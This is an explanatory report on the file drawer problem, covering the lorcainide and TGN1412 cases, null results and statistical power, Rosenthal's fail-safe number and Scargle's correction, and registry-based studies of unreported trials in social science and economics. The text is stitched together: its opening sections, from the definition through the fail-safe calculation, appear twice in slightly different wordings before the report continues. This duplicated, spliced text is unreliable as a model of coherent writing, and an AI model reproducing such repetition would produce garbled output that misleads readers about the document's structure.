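# The file drawer problem: unpublished failed experiments and the repeated work they cause

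## What is the file drawer problem?

The file drawer problem is the loss of knowledge when researchers run experiments and never report them. Most discussion of it concerns experiments that did not give the hoped-for result, since researchers have least reason to write those up. Journal readers then see only a selection of the evidence, and people planning new experiments cannot tell that somebody has already tried them. The name comes from psychology and dates from 1979, but the problem also occurs in medicine, ecology and physics.

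The James Lind Library, an online history of medical testing, describes a well-known drug trial from 1980 in its essay *Dealing with biased reporting of the available evidence*. Alan Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, to 49 heart attack patients. Nine died, compared with one in a placebo group of about the same size. The team put the difference down to chance, work on the drug stopped for commercial reasons, and the trial stayed unpublished for 13 years. Meanwhile, other researchers kept testing drugs of the same kind. In an American trial reported in 1989, 56 of 730 heart attack patients given encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 given placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

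Publishing the trial in 1980 would have given an earlier warning, but Chalmers (2015), a specialist in reviewing medical evidence, is cautious about concluding that it would have prevented all this. Cowley's team had trouble finding a journal for the paper even in the 1990s, and one member recalled adding the words "publication bias" to the title, perhaps as a last attempt to get it published. By the late 1980s, reviews of the published trials were already showing that these drugs were likely to kill people, yet doctors kept prescribing them and researchers kept testing them. Some of the later testing therefore happened because people did not read, or did not heed, the journals.

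### Failed experiments, null results and false positives

A *failed experiment* is one that did not give the hoped-for result, whether because the idea was wrong, the test was too weak or somebody did the work badly. The physicist Caitlin Duffy describes one in *The importance of publishing null results* (2021). Duffy and a colleague used a 33-tesla magnetic field and a powerful laser to study a superconductor. The light ionised the helium gas around the sample, and the resulting plasma hid the signal. They found settings that avoided the plasma, but at those settings they could not reach the temperatures they needed. They learned nothing about the superconductor, but they did learn something about the equipment, which they passed on to its other users.

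The term *null result* is narrower and means a result that gives no clear evidence of the effect the researchers tested for. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 53 heads. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so the result gives no good reason to think the coin favours heads.

Getting 60 heads would change the conclusion, because a fair coin gives 60 or more only about 3% of the time. Researchers call a result *statistically significant* when it would be rare if there were no effect. By convention, "rare" usually means less than 5% of the time.

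The value of a null result depends on the *power* of the test, the probability that it finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A test of ten tosses needs at least nine heads to reach significance, which happens only about 5% of the time with this coin. A hundred tosses raise the power to a little over 60%, and a thousand make detection almost certain. A null result after ten tosses is therefore almost no evidence against a bias of this size. After a thousand tosses, it is an *informative null result*, meaning that the test would probably have found the effect if it existed, so others have little reason to test that coin for the same bias.

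A *false positive* is a significant result where there is no real effect. Under the 5% convention, some will occur by chance. If twenty people each test a fair coin, on average about one will get a significant result and may honestly believe that the coin is biased.

A failed experiment can still produce a result that isn't null. The lorcainide trial failed, but nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. If the placebo group also had 49 patients, chance alone would split ten deaths at least that unevenly in fewer than 2% of trials. A team testing whether the drug killed people would have had a significant finding.

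### Where the name comes from

People suspected that failures go unrecorded long before the problem had a name. When Diagoras of Melos was shown portraits that sailors had hung in a temple in thanks for surviving shipwreck, he is said to have asked where the portraits of the drowned were. In 1792 the Scottish physician John Ferriar urged doctors to record the treatments that failed as well as those that worked.

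In *Publication decisions and their possible effects on inferences drawn from tests of significance* (1959), the statistician Theodore Sterling examined four psychology journals and found 294 articles that used significance tests, 286 of which reported a significant result. For that to be a fair record of the experiments psychologists were running, nearly every idea they tested would have had to be right, and nearly every test would have needed a power of 97% or more. Sterling also found no article that repeated an earlier published experiment. He worried that researchers who did not know of a null result would run the same test again until one of them got a significant result by luck and a journal printed it, so that the repeated work would help fill the literature with false results.

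Twenty years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal introduced the image of the file drawer in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979). The article started from the fact that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area researchers have carried out but never reported. It then described the worst case. If a thousand laboratories look for an effect that does not exist, about 50 of them, or 5%, will get a statistically significant result by chance and publish it. The other 950 will put their null results in a drawer. A reader of the journals will then see only the 50 studies that wrongly report an effect.

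Rosenthal called this the "extreme view" and did not think psychology was really like that. The psychology blog Crystal Prison Zone (2016) points out that the article's famous calculation was meant to show that published findings could not all be the 5% that succeed by chance.

### What counts as the file drawer

It helps to distinguish "file drawer" from "publication bias", though many authors use the terms interchangeably. The NASA scientist Jeffrey Scargle, in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (1999), defines *publication bias* as existing when the probability that a study reaches the literature depends on its results. He lists 14 steps between starting a study and having its data included in a later analysis, including finishing the work as planned, writing the paper, getting it past referees, paying the journal's charges and, near the end, having someone find it in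 a literature search. People make decisions at each step, so the study's results can influence any of those decisions.

The *file drawer* is the set of studies that researchers carried out but never reported, for whatever reason. A field could have a very large file drawer and no publication bias. If random fires destroyed the notebooks of half of all laboratories, the surviving papers would be a smaller but fair sample, yet researchers would still repeat many of the lost experiments.

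*Selective reporting* occurs within published studies. The James Lind Library cites evidence that researchers sometimes leave out outcomes that do not support the conclusion they hoped for. Others report the disappointing result but draw attention away from it. A report in Science (2013) describes a study by Isabelle Boutron, Douglas Altman and colleagues of published trials that had missed their original goal. They found what they called "spin" in 13 titles, 49 abstracts and 21 results sections. Some papers compared patients before and after treatment, although the trial had a comparison group. One compared its treated patients with a placebo group from a different study. Boutron said that the papers were open about the missed goal. A careful reader could therefore still learn that the treatment had failed, which would not be possible if the trial had gone unpublished.

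Failed experiments often go unpublished without anyone meaning to hide them. The results are filed away, and hardly anyone looks at them again. According to the editorial *It's never too late to publish an abandoned trial*, academics commonly leave trials unpublished because they have busy clinical posts, move to other projects, change fields or start a family. *Neglect Negative Data No More* (2015), an essay from the US National Institutes of Health, describes students and postdocs who have limited time in a laboratory and treat negative data as a signal to start on something else.

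Some results are also kept secret deliberately, especially when the experiment concerns a product. Decullier, Chan and Chapuis (2009), in *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials*, asked French investigators what had become of their drug trials. Confidentiality was the main reason they gave for not publishing phase I trials, the small early studies that usually give a drug to people for the first time.

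Leaving a trial unpublished can put people in later trials at risk. On 13 March 2006, in a London hospital unit, six healthy men received TGN1412, a new antibody that stimulates the immune system. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion began at eight in the morning and the sixth at nine, symptoms started within an hour or two, and by midnight all six men needed intensive care. Decullier and colleagues write that the injuries might have been avoidable had people known the results of an earlier, unpublished trial of a similar antibody. Anyone trying to get such results published needs to know whether they were withheld through policy or neglect, since a reminder may work on a busy doctor but will not work on a company that regards the data as its property.

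### Two harms

One harm is a distorted literature. Several European countries approved the antidepressant reboxetine on the strength of published studies that showed it beating a placebo. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Science in a Filing Cabinet* recounts how the German institute that assesses medical treatments then obtained the unpublished trials from Pfizer, the manufacturer. They held three times as much data as had ever been in print, and with them included the institute concluded that the drug did not work. (A reanalysis in 2011 disputed this and found a benefit in severe depression, so the case shows how far hidden data can move a verdict better than it settles what the drug does.)

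The other harm, and the main concern of this report, is repeated work. *Wasteful duplication* means repeating an experiment that the researcher would not have run if they had known an earlier result. It differs from *replication*, in which a researcher knows of an experiment and repeats it to check the result. The same procedure can be either, depending on what the researcher knew.

The two harms usually occur together, but a measure of one is not a measure of the other. If the two physicists had kept quiet about Duffy's plasma, no published estimate would have been wrong as a result, because nobody averages equipment trouble into a finding. The next team to book the laser could still have lost time in the same way.

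### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Statisticians have focused mostly on distortion, and Rosenthal proposed a way to put a limit on it. Because the studies in the drawer cannot be counted, he calculated how many there would have to be to overturn a published conclusion.

The calculation uses *Z scores*, which measure how far a result is from the one expected if there were no effect, in units of typical chance variation. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about five, so 60 heads has a Z score of 2. To combine several studies, researchers add up their Z scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies. The result can be treated like the Z score of one large study. It counts as significant if it exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time by chance alone.

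Now suppose that there are k published studies and X hidden ones, and that the hidden ones average a Z of exactly zero. They add nothing to the sum, but they increase the number one divides by. The conclusion stops being significant when

(sum of Z) / √(k + X) = 1.645

and solving for X gives the *fail-safe number*:

X = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Take ten published studies, each with a Z of 2, as if ten people had each reported 60 heads in 100 tosses. The sum is 20, its square is 400, and 400 divided by 2.706 is about 148. Subtracting the ten published studies leaves about 138. Rosenthal proposed 5k + 10 as a tolerance level, a number of hidden studies larger than one would reasonably expect to exist. For ten studies that is 60. Since 138 is well above 60, the conclusion counts as safe.

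Scargle objects to the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. If there is no effect, all the studies together average zero, but the published ones are those that came out high, so the rest must average less than zero. With the top 5% removed, the rest average a Z of about −0.11. In the coin example, the people who filed their results got an average of about 49.5 heads, not 50.

Half a head sounds negligible, but every study in the drawer now pulls the sum down as well as diluting it. The condition becomes

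(20 − 0.1085X) / √(10 + X) = 1.645

which gives an X of about 59. That is less than half of 138, and it falls just under the tolerance level of 60. The same ten studies go from comfortably safe to marginally unsafe through a correction of about a tenth of a unit per hidden study.

The correction depends on the assumption of no effect. If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the unpublished results would average about 53 heads, and including them would strengthen the evidence that the coin is biased. I don't think this defends the original formula, though, because the formula is meant to examine the possibility that there is no effect.

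## What is the file drawer problem?

The file drawer problem is the loss of knowledge when researchers run experiments and never report them. Most discussion of it concerns experiments that did not give the hoped-for result. Journal readers then see only a selection of the evidence, and researchers planning new experiments cannot tell that someone has already tried theirs. The name comes from psychology and dates from 1979, but the problem also occurs in medicine, ecology and physics.

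*Dealing with biased reporting of the available evidence*, an essay in the James Lind Library, an online history of medical testing, describes a well-known case from 1980. Alan Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, to 49 heart attack patients. Nine of them died, compared with one in a placebo group of about the same size. The team attributed the difference to chance, work on the drug stopped for commercial reasons, and the trial went unpublished for 13 years. Meanwhile, other researchers kept testing similar drugs. In an American trial reported in 1989, 56 of 730 heart attack patients died on encainide or flecainide, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial.

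A paper in 1980 would have given an earlier warning, but some of the later testing happened because people did not read, or did not heed, what was already in the journals. Chalmers (2015), a specialist in reviewing medical evidence, notes that by the late 1980s reviews of published trials were showing that these drugs were likely to be lethal, yet doctors kept prescribing them and researchers kept testing them. Cowley's team also had trouble finding a journal for the paper, and one member recalled adding the words "publication bias" to the title as perhaps a last throw of the dice.

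### Failed experiments, null results and false positives

A *failed experiment* is one that did not give the hoped-for result, whether because the idea was wrong, the test was too weak or somebody did the work badly. *The importance of publishing null results* (Duffy, 2021) describes one from physics. Duffy and a colleague used a 33-tesla magnetic field and a powerful laser to study a superconductor. The light ionised the helium gas around the sample, and the resulting plasma hid the signal. They found settings that avoided the plasma, but at those settings they could not reach the temperatures they needed. The measurement failed, but they passed on what they had learned about the equipment to its other users.

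The term *null result* is narrower and means a result that gives no clear evidence of the effect the researchers tested for. Suppose someone suspects that a coin favours heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 53 heads. A fair coin gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so the tosses give no good reason to think the coin favours heads.

With 60 heads the conclusion would change, because a fair coin gives 60 or more only about 3% of the time. Researchers call a result *statistically significant* when it would be rare if there were no effect, and by convention "rare" usually means less than 5% of the time.

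How informative a null result is depends on the test's *power*, which is the probability that it finds an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. In ten tosses, it would take at least nine heads to reach significance, which happens only about 5% of the time with this coin. A hundred tosses raise the power to a little over 60%, and a thousand make detection almost certain. A null result after ten tosses is therefore almost no evidence against a bias of that size. After a thousand tosses, it is an *informative null result*, meaning that the test would probably have found the effect, so anyone else planning to test that coin for the same bias has little reason to do so.

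A *false positive* is a significant result where there is no real effect. The 5% convention makes some of them inevitable. If twenty people each test a fair coin, on average about one will get a significant result and may honestly believe the coin is crooked.

The lorcainide trial was a failed experiment, but its death count would have been a significant finding for a team testing whether the drug killed people. If the placebo group also had 49 patients, chance alone would split ten deaths at least as unevenly as nine to one in fewer than 2% of trials.

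### Where the name comes from

People suspected that missing failures distort the evidence long before the file drawer problem had a name. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, retells an anecdote about Diagoras of Melos, a Greek of the fifth century BC. Someone showed Diagoras portraits that shipwreck survivors had hung in a temple to thank the gods, and offered them as proof that the gods intervene. Diagoras asked where the portraits of the drowned were. In 1792, according to the James Lind Library, the Scottish physician John Ferriar urged doctors to record failed treatments as well as successful ones.

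The statistician Theodore Sterling examined four psychology journals for *Publication decisions and their possible effects on inferences drawn from tests of significance* (1959) and found 294 articles that used significance tests, of which 286 reported a significant result. For these articles to fairly represent the experiments psychologists were running, nearly every idea they tested would have had to be right, and their tests would have needed a power of about 97%. None of the articles repeated an earlier published experiment. Sterling worried that researchers who did not know of a null result would run the same test again until one of them got a significant result by luck and a journal published it, so that the repeated work would help add false findings to the literature.

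Twenty years later, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal introduced the image of the file drawer in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (1979). He noted that nobody can tell how many studies in a given area researchers have carried out but never reported. In the worst case he described, a thousand laboratories look for an effect that does not exist. About 50 of them, the 5% expected at the conventional significance threshold, get a false positive and publish it. The other 950 put their null results in a drawer, so journal readers see only the 50 studies that all report the same nonexistent effect.

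Rosenthal called this the "extreme view" and did not think it described psychology. The psychology blog Crystal Prison Zone (2016) points out that Rosenthal used the article's most famous calculation to argue that the published findings were not just the lucky 5%.

### What counts as the file drawer

It helps to distinguish "file drawer" from "publication bias", though many authors use the terms interchangeably. *Publication bias*, as the NASA scientist Scargle defines it, exists when the probability that a study reaches the literature depends on its results. Scargle lists 14 steps between starting a study and having its data included in a later analysis. They include finishing the work as planned, writing the paper, getting it past referees, paying the journal's charges and, near the end, having someone find it in a literature search. People make decisions at each step, so a study's results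 can influence any of the steps.

The *file drawer* is the set of studies that researchers carried out but never reported, for whatever reason. A field could have a very large file drawer and no publication bias. If random fires destroyed the notebooks of half of all laboratories, the surviving papers would be a smaller sample but a fair one, and researchers would still repeat many of the lost experiments.

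*Selective reporting* happens within published studies. The James Lind Library cites evidence that researchers sometimes leave out outcomes that do not support the conclusion they hoped for. Others report the disappointing result but draw attention away from it. According to a report in Science (2013), Douglas Altman and Isabelle Boutron examined published trials that had missed their original goal and found "spin" in 13 titles, 49 abstracts and 21 results sections. Some papers compared patients before and after treatment, although the trial had a comparison group. One compared its treated patients with a placebo group from a different study. Unlike unpublished studies, these papers still let a careful reader learn that the treatment had failed, since, according to Boutron, they were open about the missed goal.

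Often nobody set out to hide a failed experiment, although the phrase "hidden failure" suggests that somebody did. According to the editorial *It's never too late to publish an abandoned trial*, academics commonly leave trials unpublished because they have busy clinical posts, move to other projects, change fields or start a family. *Neglect Negative Data No More* (2015), an essay from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes students and postdocs with limited time in a laboratory who treat negative data as a signal to start on something else. Hardly anyone returns to the results once they are filed.

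Some results also go unpublished because of deliberate secrecy, especially when the experiment concerns a product. Decullier, Chan and Chapuis (2009), in *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials*, asked French investigators what had become of their drug trials. Confidentiality was the main reason the investigators gave for not publishing phase I trials, the small early studies in which people generally receive a drug for the first time.

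Failing to publish results at that stage can be dangerous. On 13 March 2006, in London, six healthy men received TGN1412, a new antibody that stimulates the immune system. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first infusion began at eight in the morning and the sixth at nine, symptoms started within an hour or two, and by midnight all six men were in hospital in need of intensive care. Decullier and colleagues write that the volunteers might have escaped this had people known the results of an earlier, unpublished trial of a similar antibody. Anyone who wants to get such results published needs to know whether policy or neglect kept them unpublished, since a reminder may work on a busy doctor but will not work on a company that regards the data as its property.

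### Two harms

One harm is a distorted literature. Several European countries approved the antidepressant reboxetine after published studies suggested that it beat a placebo. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Science in a Filing Cabinet* recounts how the German institute that assesses medical treatments then obtained unpublished trial data from Pfizer, the manufacturer. There was three times as much of it as had ever been in print, and with it included the institute concluded that the drug did not work. (A reanalysis in 2011 disputed this and found a benefit in severe depression, so the case is better evidence of how far hidden data can move a verdict than of what the drug does.)

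The other harm is repeated work, the main concern of this report. *Wasteful duplication* occurs when researchers repeat an experiment they would not have run if they had known an earlier result. It differs from *replication*, in which researchers know of an experiment and repeat it on purpose to check the result.

A measure of one harm is not a measure of the other, though the measures are easy to confuse because the harms usually occur together. The plasma in Duffy's experiment could have caused one without the other. If the two physicists had kept quiet about it, no published estimate would have been wrong, because nobody averages equipment trouble into a finding, but the next team to book the laser could still have lost time in the same way.

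### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Because no one can count the studies in the drawer, Rosenthal proposed a way to put a limit on the distortion by estimating how many there would have to be before a published conclusion no longer held.

The calculation uses *Z scores*, which measure how far a result lies from what one would expect with no effect, in units of the typical chance variation. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically strays from 50 by about five, so 60 heads is a Z of 2. To combine several studies, one adds their Z scores and divides by the square root of the number of studies. The result behaves like the Z score of one large study, and it counts as significant if it exceeds 1.645, which chance alone exceeds 5% of the time.

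Now suppose that there are k published studies and X hidden ones, and that the hidden ones average a Z of exactly zero. They add nothing to the sum, but they increase the number one divides by. The conclusion stops being significant when

(sum of Z) / √(k + X) = 1.645

and solving for X gives the *fail-safe number*:

X = (sum of Z)² / 2.706 − k

where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Take ten published studies, each with a Z of 2, as if ten people had each reported 60 heads in 100 tosses. The sum is 20, its square is 400, and 400 divided by 2.706 is about 148. Subtracting the ten published studies leaves about 138. Rosenthal proposed 5k + 10 as a tolerance level, a rough figure for more hidden studies than one would reasonably expect to exist. For ten studies that is 60. Since 138 is well above 60, the conclusion counts as safe.

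Scargle objects to the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. If there is no effect, all the studies together average zero, published and unpublished. The published ones are those that came out high, so the rest must average less than zero. With the top 5% removed, the rest average a Z of about −0.11. In the coin example, the people who filed their results got an average of about 49.5 heads rather than 50.

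Half a head sounds negligible, but every study in the drawer now pulls the sum down as well as diluting it. The condition becomes

(20 − 0.1085X) / √(10 + X) = 1.645

which gives an X of about 59. That is less than half of 138, and it falls just under the tolerance level of 60.

The correction assumes that there is no effect. If the coin really landed heads 55% of the time, the filed results would average about 53 heads, and including them would strengthen the evidence that the coin is biased. This does not fix the original formula, though, because the formula is meant to test the possibility that there is no effect.

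The fail-safe formula's error is larger for large literatures. Scargle considers Rosenthal's extreme case, in which 50 false positives are published and 950 null results are filed away, or 19 hidden studies for each published one. The fail-safe formula gives a ratio of about 78. Iyengar and Greenhouse raised the same objection in 1988 and published a formula that accounts for selective publication. It gives 11.4, which is too low but much closer to 19.

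The trouble is that the fail-safe number grows roughly with the square of the number of published studies, while the number of failures that luck requires grows only in proportion. Schönemann and Scargle (2008), in *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, credit an earlier critic, Darlington, with seeing this. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin had arrived at a figure of about 65,000 for a set of 345 studies. If all 345 were the lucky 5%, Darlington reasoned, researchers need only have run 20 times 345, or 6,900. (The 345 had an average Z of only about 1.2, so they cannot all have been significant. The supposition shows the size of the error and does not describe that literature.)

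Small literatures can also pass the test when the effect does not exist. Suppose 120 laboratories study such an effect. On average, six get a false positive, with a typical Z of about 2.06. If only those six publish, the fail-safe number is about 51, which is above the tolerance level of 40. The literature therefore passes, even though every published result is a false positive and 114 null results are unpublished.

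Some of the blame belongs to users rather than Rosenthal, who offered the fail-safe number as a measure of how many null results a conclusion could tolerate. The manual for *fsn*, a function in the statistics package metafor, states that the number does not estimate how many studies are missing. Heene (2010), in *A brief history of the Fail Safe Number in Applied Research*, traces objections to 1978 and concludes that users could have known from the start that something was wrong. Fragkos and colleagues (2015), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, cite reviews in which it was still the second most common check for publication bias, with a share of 22% in psychology and 30% in ecology.

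Even a correct version of Rosenthal's formula would not measure repeated work. If there are 40 unpublished null studies alongside ten published ones, the conclusion survives under both Rosenthal's formula and Scargle's correction. Forty teams have still done the work, and neither calculation shows how many of them would have skipped it if they had heard about the first few null results.

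## How many studies go unreported, and are failures the ones missing?

Researchers have two ways to estimate how much a field leaves unreported. They can take a list of studies made before the results were known, such as a grant programme's awards or a public registry's entries, and find out what happened to each study. They can also compare the number of failures in published papers with the number they would expect.

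Following a list of studies produces a count and can show at what stage studies drop out. But it misses studies that were never listed, and good lists are rare outside medicine, where clinical trials are the best-known case of non-reporting. The second method uses published papers, which exist in every field, so it can cover a whole discipline. However, it requires a guess about how often experiments fail, and it cannot distinguish an abandoned study from one that a journal rejected or one whose disappointing result is in an appendix.

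### Survey experiments

Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers, has an unusually complete list of studies. In a survey experiment, respondents get different versions of a questionnaire, perhaps with one question worded two ways, so researchers can see whether the wording changes the answers. Researchers send TESS proposals, other scholars review them, and TESS pays to run the accepted ones on a representative sample of American adults.

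Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tracked 221 of the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. Franco and colleagues used the researchers' own descriptions to classify results as strong if they supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if they supported few or none, and mixed otherwise.

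| | Null | Mixed | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of experiments | 48 | 82 | 91 |
| Authors wrote a paper | 35% | 88% | 96% |
| Authors published it | 21% | 49% | 62% |
| Published, as a share of papers written | 59% | 56% | 64% |

Null results made up 22% of the experiments but only 9% of the published ones. Nearly all of that difference arose before any journal editor saw a paper, because authors never wrote up 31 of the 48 null results. When they did write one up, it reached print about as often as a strong result. (There were only 17 such papers, so a moderate preference among editors could have escaped notice.)

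Weak tests are unlikely to explain this. TESS requires enough statistical power, and reviewers had approved every design, so many of the 48 were probably informative null results that other researchers could have used. Franco and colleagues also found two researchers whose TESS experiments had failed and who later published support for their original hypotheses from smaller convenience samples. Anyone searching the literature on those questions would find the small successful study without learning that a better one had failed.

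Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, asked people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and the start of 2018 what had become of their projects. Of the 107 funded projects in their survey, 61 had a significant result for the main hypothesis and 46 did not. Researchers had published 75% of the significant results and 46% of the others. The gap of 30 percentage points was down from 41 in the earlier decade, and the share of null results that nobody wrote up had fallen from 65% to 28%. The journal version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), also concludes that researchers still tend not to write up insignificant results, but that this tendency is substantially weaker than it was.

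The 2023 figures probably overstate the improvement. Moniz and colleagues had no mixed category and counted 43% of their funded projects as failures, while Franco and colleagues classed only 22% as null. Some of the later failures would therefore have been "mixed" under the earlier scheme, and authors published mixed results far more often than null ones. A rough adjustment is to reclassify some of the 82 mixed experiments, picked at random, as failures until the earlier failure rate is also 43%, and to count the rest as successes. The earlier publication gap then shrinks to about 23 points, smaller than the later one, and the share of failures that nobody wrote up drops from 65% to about 39%. The later share, 28%, is still lower, but with only 46 failures in the later set, the difference could be due to chance.

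The evidence about journals is more convincing, because Moniz and colleagues asked separately about writing a paper, submitting it and getting it accepted. Among the funded projects, journals eventually accepted 82% of submitted papers with significant results and 81% of those without. The survey also covered 268 projects that TESS had turned down but researchers ran anyway, mostly with cheaper samples. For these, the acceptance rates were 72% with significant results and 80% without. Authors may have submitted only their best null results, so the abandoned ones might have been accepted less often. Still, many authors seem to give up on null results they could have published, some because they expect rejection and others because they lose interest.

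The projects that TESS turned down give some idea of what happens outside a prestigious programme. Researchers did not write up 41% of the null results from these projects, compared with 28% from the funded ones. The difference could be due to chance, but Franco and colleagues expected it, since people should be less willing to abandon data that took a competitive grant to get. If they are right, the TESS figures understate how many null results go unreported in ordinary survey research.

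### Registered trials in economics

The American Economic Association keeps a registry where economists can preregister randomised trials, which means publicly recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. *Pathways from Registration to Publication* (Leight, Asri and Imai, 2024) looked for public output from 898 field trials registered between 2013 and 2016 and found none for 123 of them (14%). Another 535 had led to a peer-reviewed publication, and the rest to working papers or other documents.

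In other registries, a larger share of studies goes unreported. Ensinck and Lakens, in *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared*, sampled 169 studies from the Open Science Framework, a platform where researchers can register studies and share materials. At least four years after registration, researchers had publicly shared 62% of them.

The 14% for economics is probably too low. Researchers registered about 22% of the published trials only after publication, so those trials could not have gone unreported. Many other trials are never registered. Leight and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 45% of the field experiments in top economics journals from 2017 to 2021 were preregistered.

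A trial can also produce a paper and still leave most of its results unreported. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) therefore split the registrations of 317 trials from 2015 to 2017 into 5,057 hypotheses and searched for a result for each one. A hypothesis was usually a single comparison, such as whether pupils who got free textbooks read better a year later than pupils who did not. Eight to nine years after registration, 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results.

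Most of these trials had not vanished. An earlier presentation of the study by Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues shows that 256 of the 317 had a paper, and that those papers gave results for an average of 52% of the hypotheses. The more a team had planned, the more went missing: trials with over ten hypotheses had results for only 32% of them. (The 42% is an average over trials, so a trial with two hypotheses counts as much as one with thirty. The share of all 5,057 hypotheses with a result is therefore probably lower.)

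The search also used a broad definition of "available." Only 35% of hypotheses had a result in the main body of a paper. The figure drops to 20% if the result must also match the registered hypothesis without modification and be reasonably easy to find.

Of the available results, 64% were null, and Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little evidence that null results were more likely to be missing than significant ones. In the TESS experiments, by contrast, authors published strong results three times as often as null ones.

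### Asking authors for the missing results

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then tested what would get the authors to report the rest of their results. They randomly assigned the trials to a control group or one of three approaches. Some authors received an email encouraging them to report their results, with a blank form. Others received a form that the team had already filled in with its reading of each hypothesis and the closest result it had found, and were asked to supply or explain whatever was missing. A third group received the filled-in form and an offer of either 30 hours of research assistance or $1,500.

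The blank form had no significant effect on the number of available results. The filled-in form raised the share of hypotheses with results by 6.2 percentage points and reduced the share with neither a result nor an explanation by 16.4 points. More authors replied by email when they got the filled-in form (76%) than when they got the blank one (51%). Offering research assistance and money made no further difference. Six teams used the assistance, and none took the money.

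Authors pointed the team to results for 221 hypotheses, but only 25% of these, about 55 results, had not already been public. Another 56% were public but buried where the team had missed them. The remaining 19% were public results that the team had found and judged inconsistent with the registered hypothesis. Buried results can still lead to repeated work, because someone planning an experiment is unlikely to search an old paper more thoroughly than a team whose job was to find those results.

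The explanations for missing results covered 653 hypotheses from 48 trials. For about half of these, the intervention had failed or never taken place, or it had gone ahead but the researchers had no data on the outcome. For another 20%, the researchers had the data but had not yet analysed them, and for 19% they thought the test had too little power. Many of the 58% of hypotheses without results were therefore never tested. Some of these still belong to failed experiments in the broad sense, and a later team with a similar plan would want to know that, for example, schools had refused to hand out the textbooks.

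Part of the evidence that null results are not the ones missing is that 68% of the newly available results were null, close to the 64% among those available before. But the new results came from only 27 trials, whose authors had chosen to cooperate, and most of the results were already public. An author with an embarrassing null result could have ignored the email. The experiment makes it unlikely that nearly all unreported results are null, but a moderate bias could have gone undetected.

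There are also signs of bias in where results appear. Economists can publish null results, but probably not where most other economists will see them. In the five most prestigious economics journals, 51% of the available results were null, compared with 66% in other journals. Leight and colleagues found that trials whose abstracts reported more null results were less likely to reach a top-five journal.

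### Trials that nobody wrote up

Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, tried to find every randomised trial of cheap programmes that use text messages, phone calls or apps to help parents support their children's education. They searched six trial registries, 16 funders' grant databases and many other sources, and emailed researchers. They found 82 trials, of which 24 had produced no written report of any kind. Some of the 24 may never have started, because the count includes any trial with evidence that someone planned to run it.

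Nobody outside the teams that ran the 24 unwritten trials knows what they found, but a sample size was recorded for 21 of them. That is enough for the statistical model to estimate how likely authors are to write up each kind of result, using the sizes of the unwritten trials and the sizes and results of the written ones. Small trials have less power to detect an effect, so if the unwritten trials are mostly small, one possible reason is that their authors got null results and gave up.

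For test scores, the outcome with the best data, the model estimates that authors write up 87% of significant results and 75% of null ones. The gaps are wider for grades, attendance and enrolment, where the estimates are 99% for significant results and between 60% and 74% for null ones. Those figures rest on few trials, though, and 99% is close to the highest value the model allows.

The missing results are probably only mildly disappointing. Bergman and Chowanajin estimate that the trials that were never written up found effects smaller by 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pupils typically differ). After correction for the missing trials, the average effect on test scores is 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. There is no sign that the programmes did harm in many of the missing trials.

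Bergman and Chowanajin also repeated the calculation without the 24 unwritten trials, as anyone without a list would have to. The answer hardly changed for test scores. For the other outcomes, using only the written studies made authors' preference for significant results look orders of magnitude stronger than it did in the full data. This is a reason to be cautious about estimates based only on published work.

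### Working backwards from published papers

As early as 1959, Sterling counted the significant results in psychology journals. Daniele Fanelli's *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012) examined papers from across the sciences and found that the share reporting support for their hypothesis rose between 1990 and 2007. This may be because more failures went unreported, but researchers may also have chosen safer hypotheses or described similar results more favourably.

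Another approach compares small studies with large ones. If the small studies report bigger effects, researchers usually suspect that other small studies found little and went unpublished. But in Bergman and Chowanajin's model, larger trials tended to have smaller true effects even after the correction for trials that were never written up, probably because researchers who expect a small effect plan a bigger trial to detect it. Small published studies would then show bigger effects even if no studies were missing.

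In the largest study so far, *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to extract information from 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. About 39,800 of the articles used statistical tests. Of these, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% reported at least one null result, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

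To judge how odd this is, Briggs and colleagues estimated how often political scientists should be getting null results. They took an average power of 25% from earlier research on the discipline and assumed, generously, that three quarters of the hypotheses are correct. With the usual 5% threshold, the probability that a test gives a null result is then

1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80

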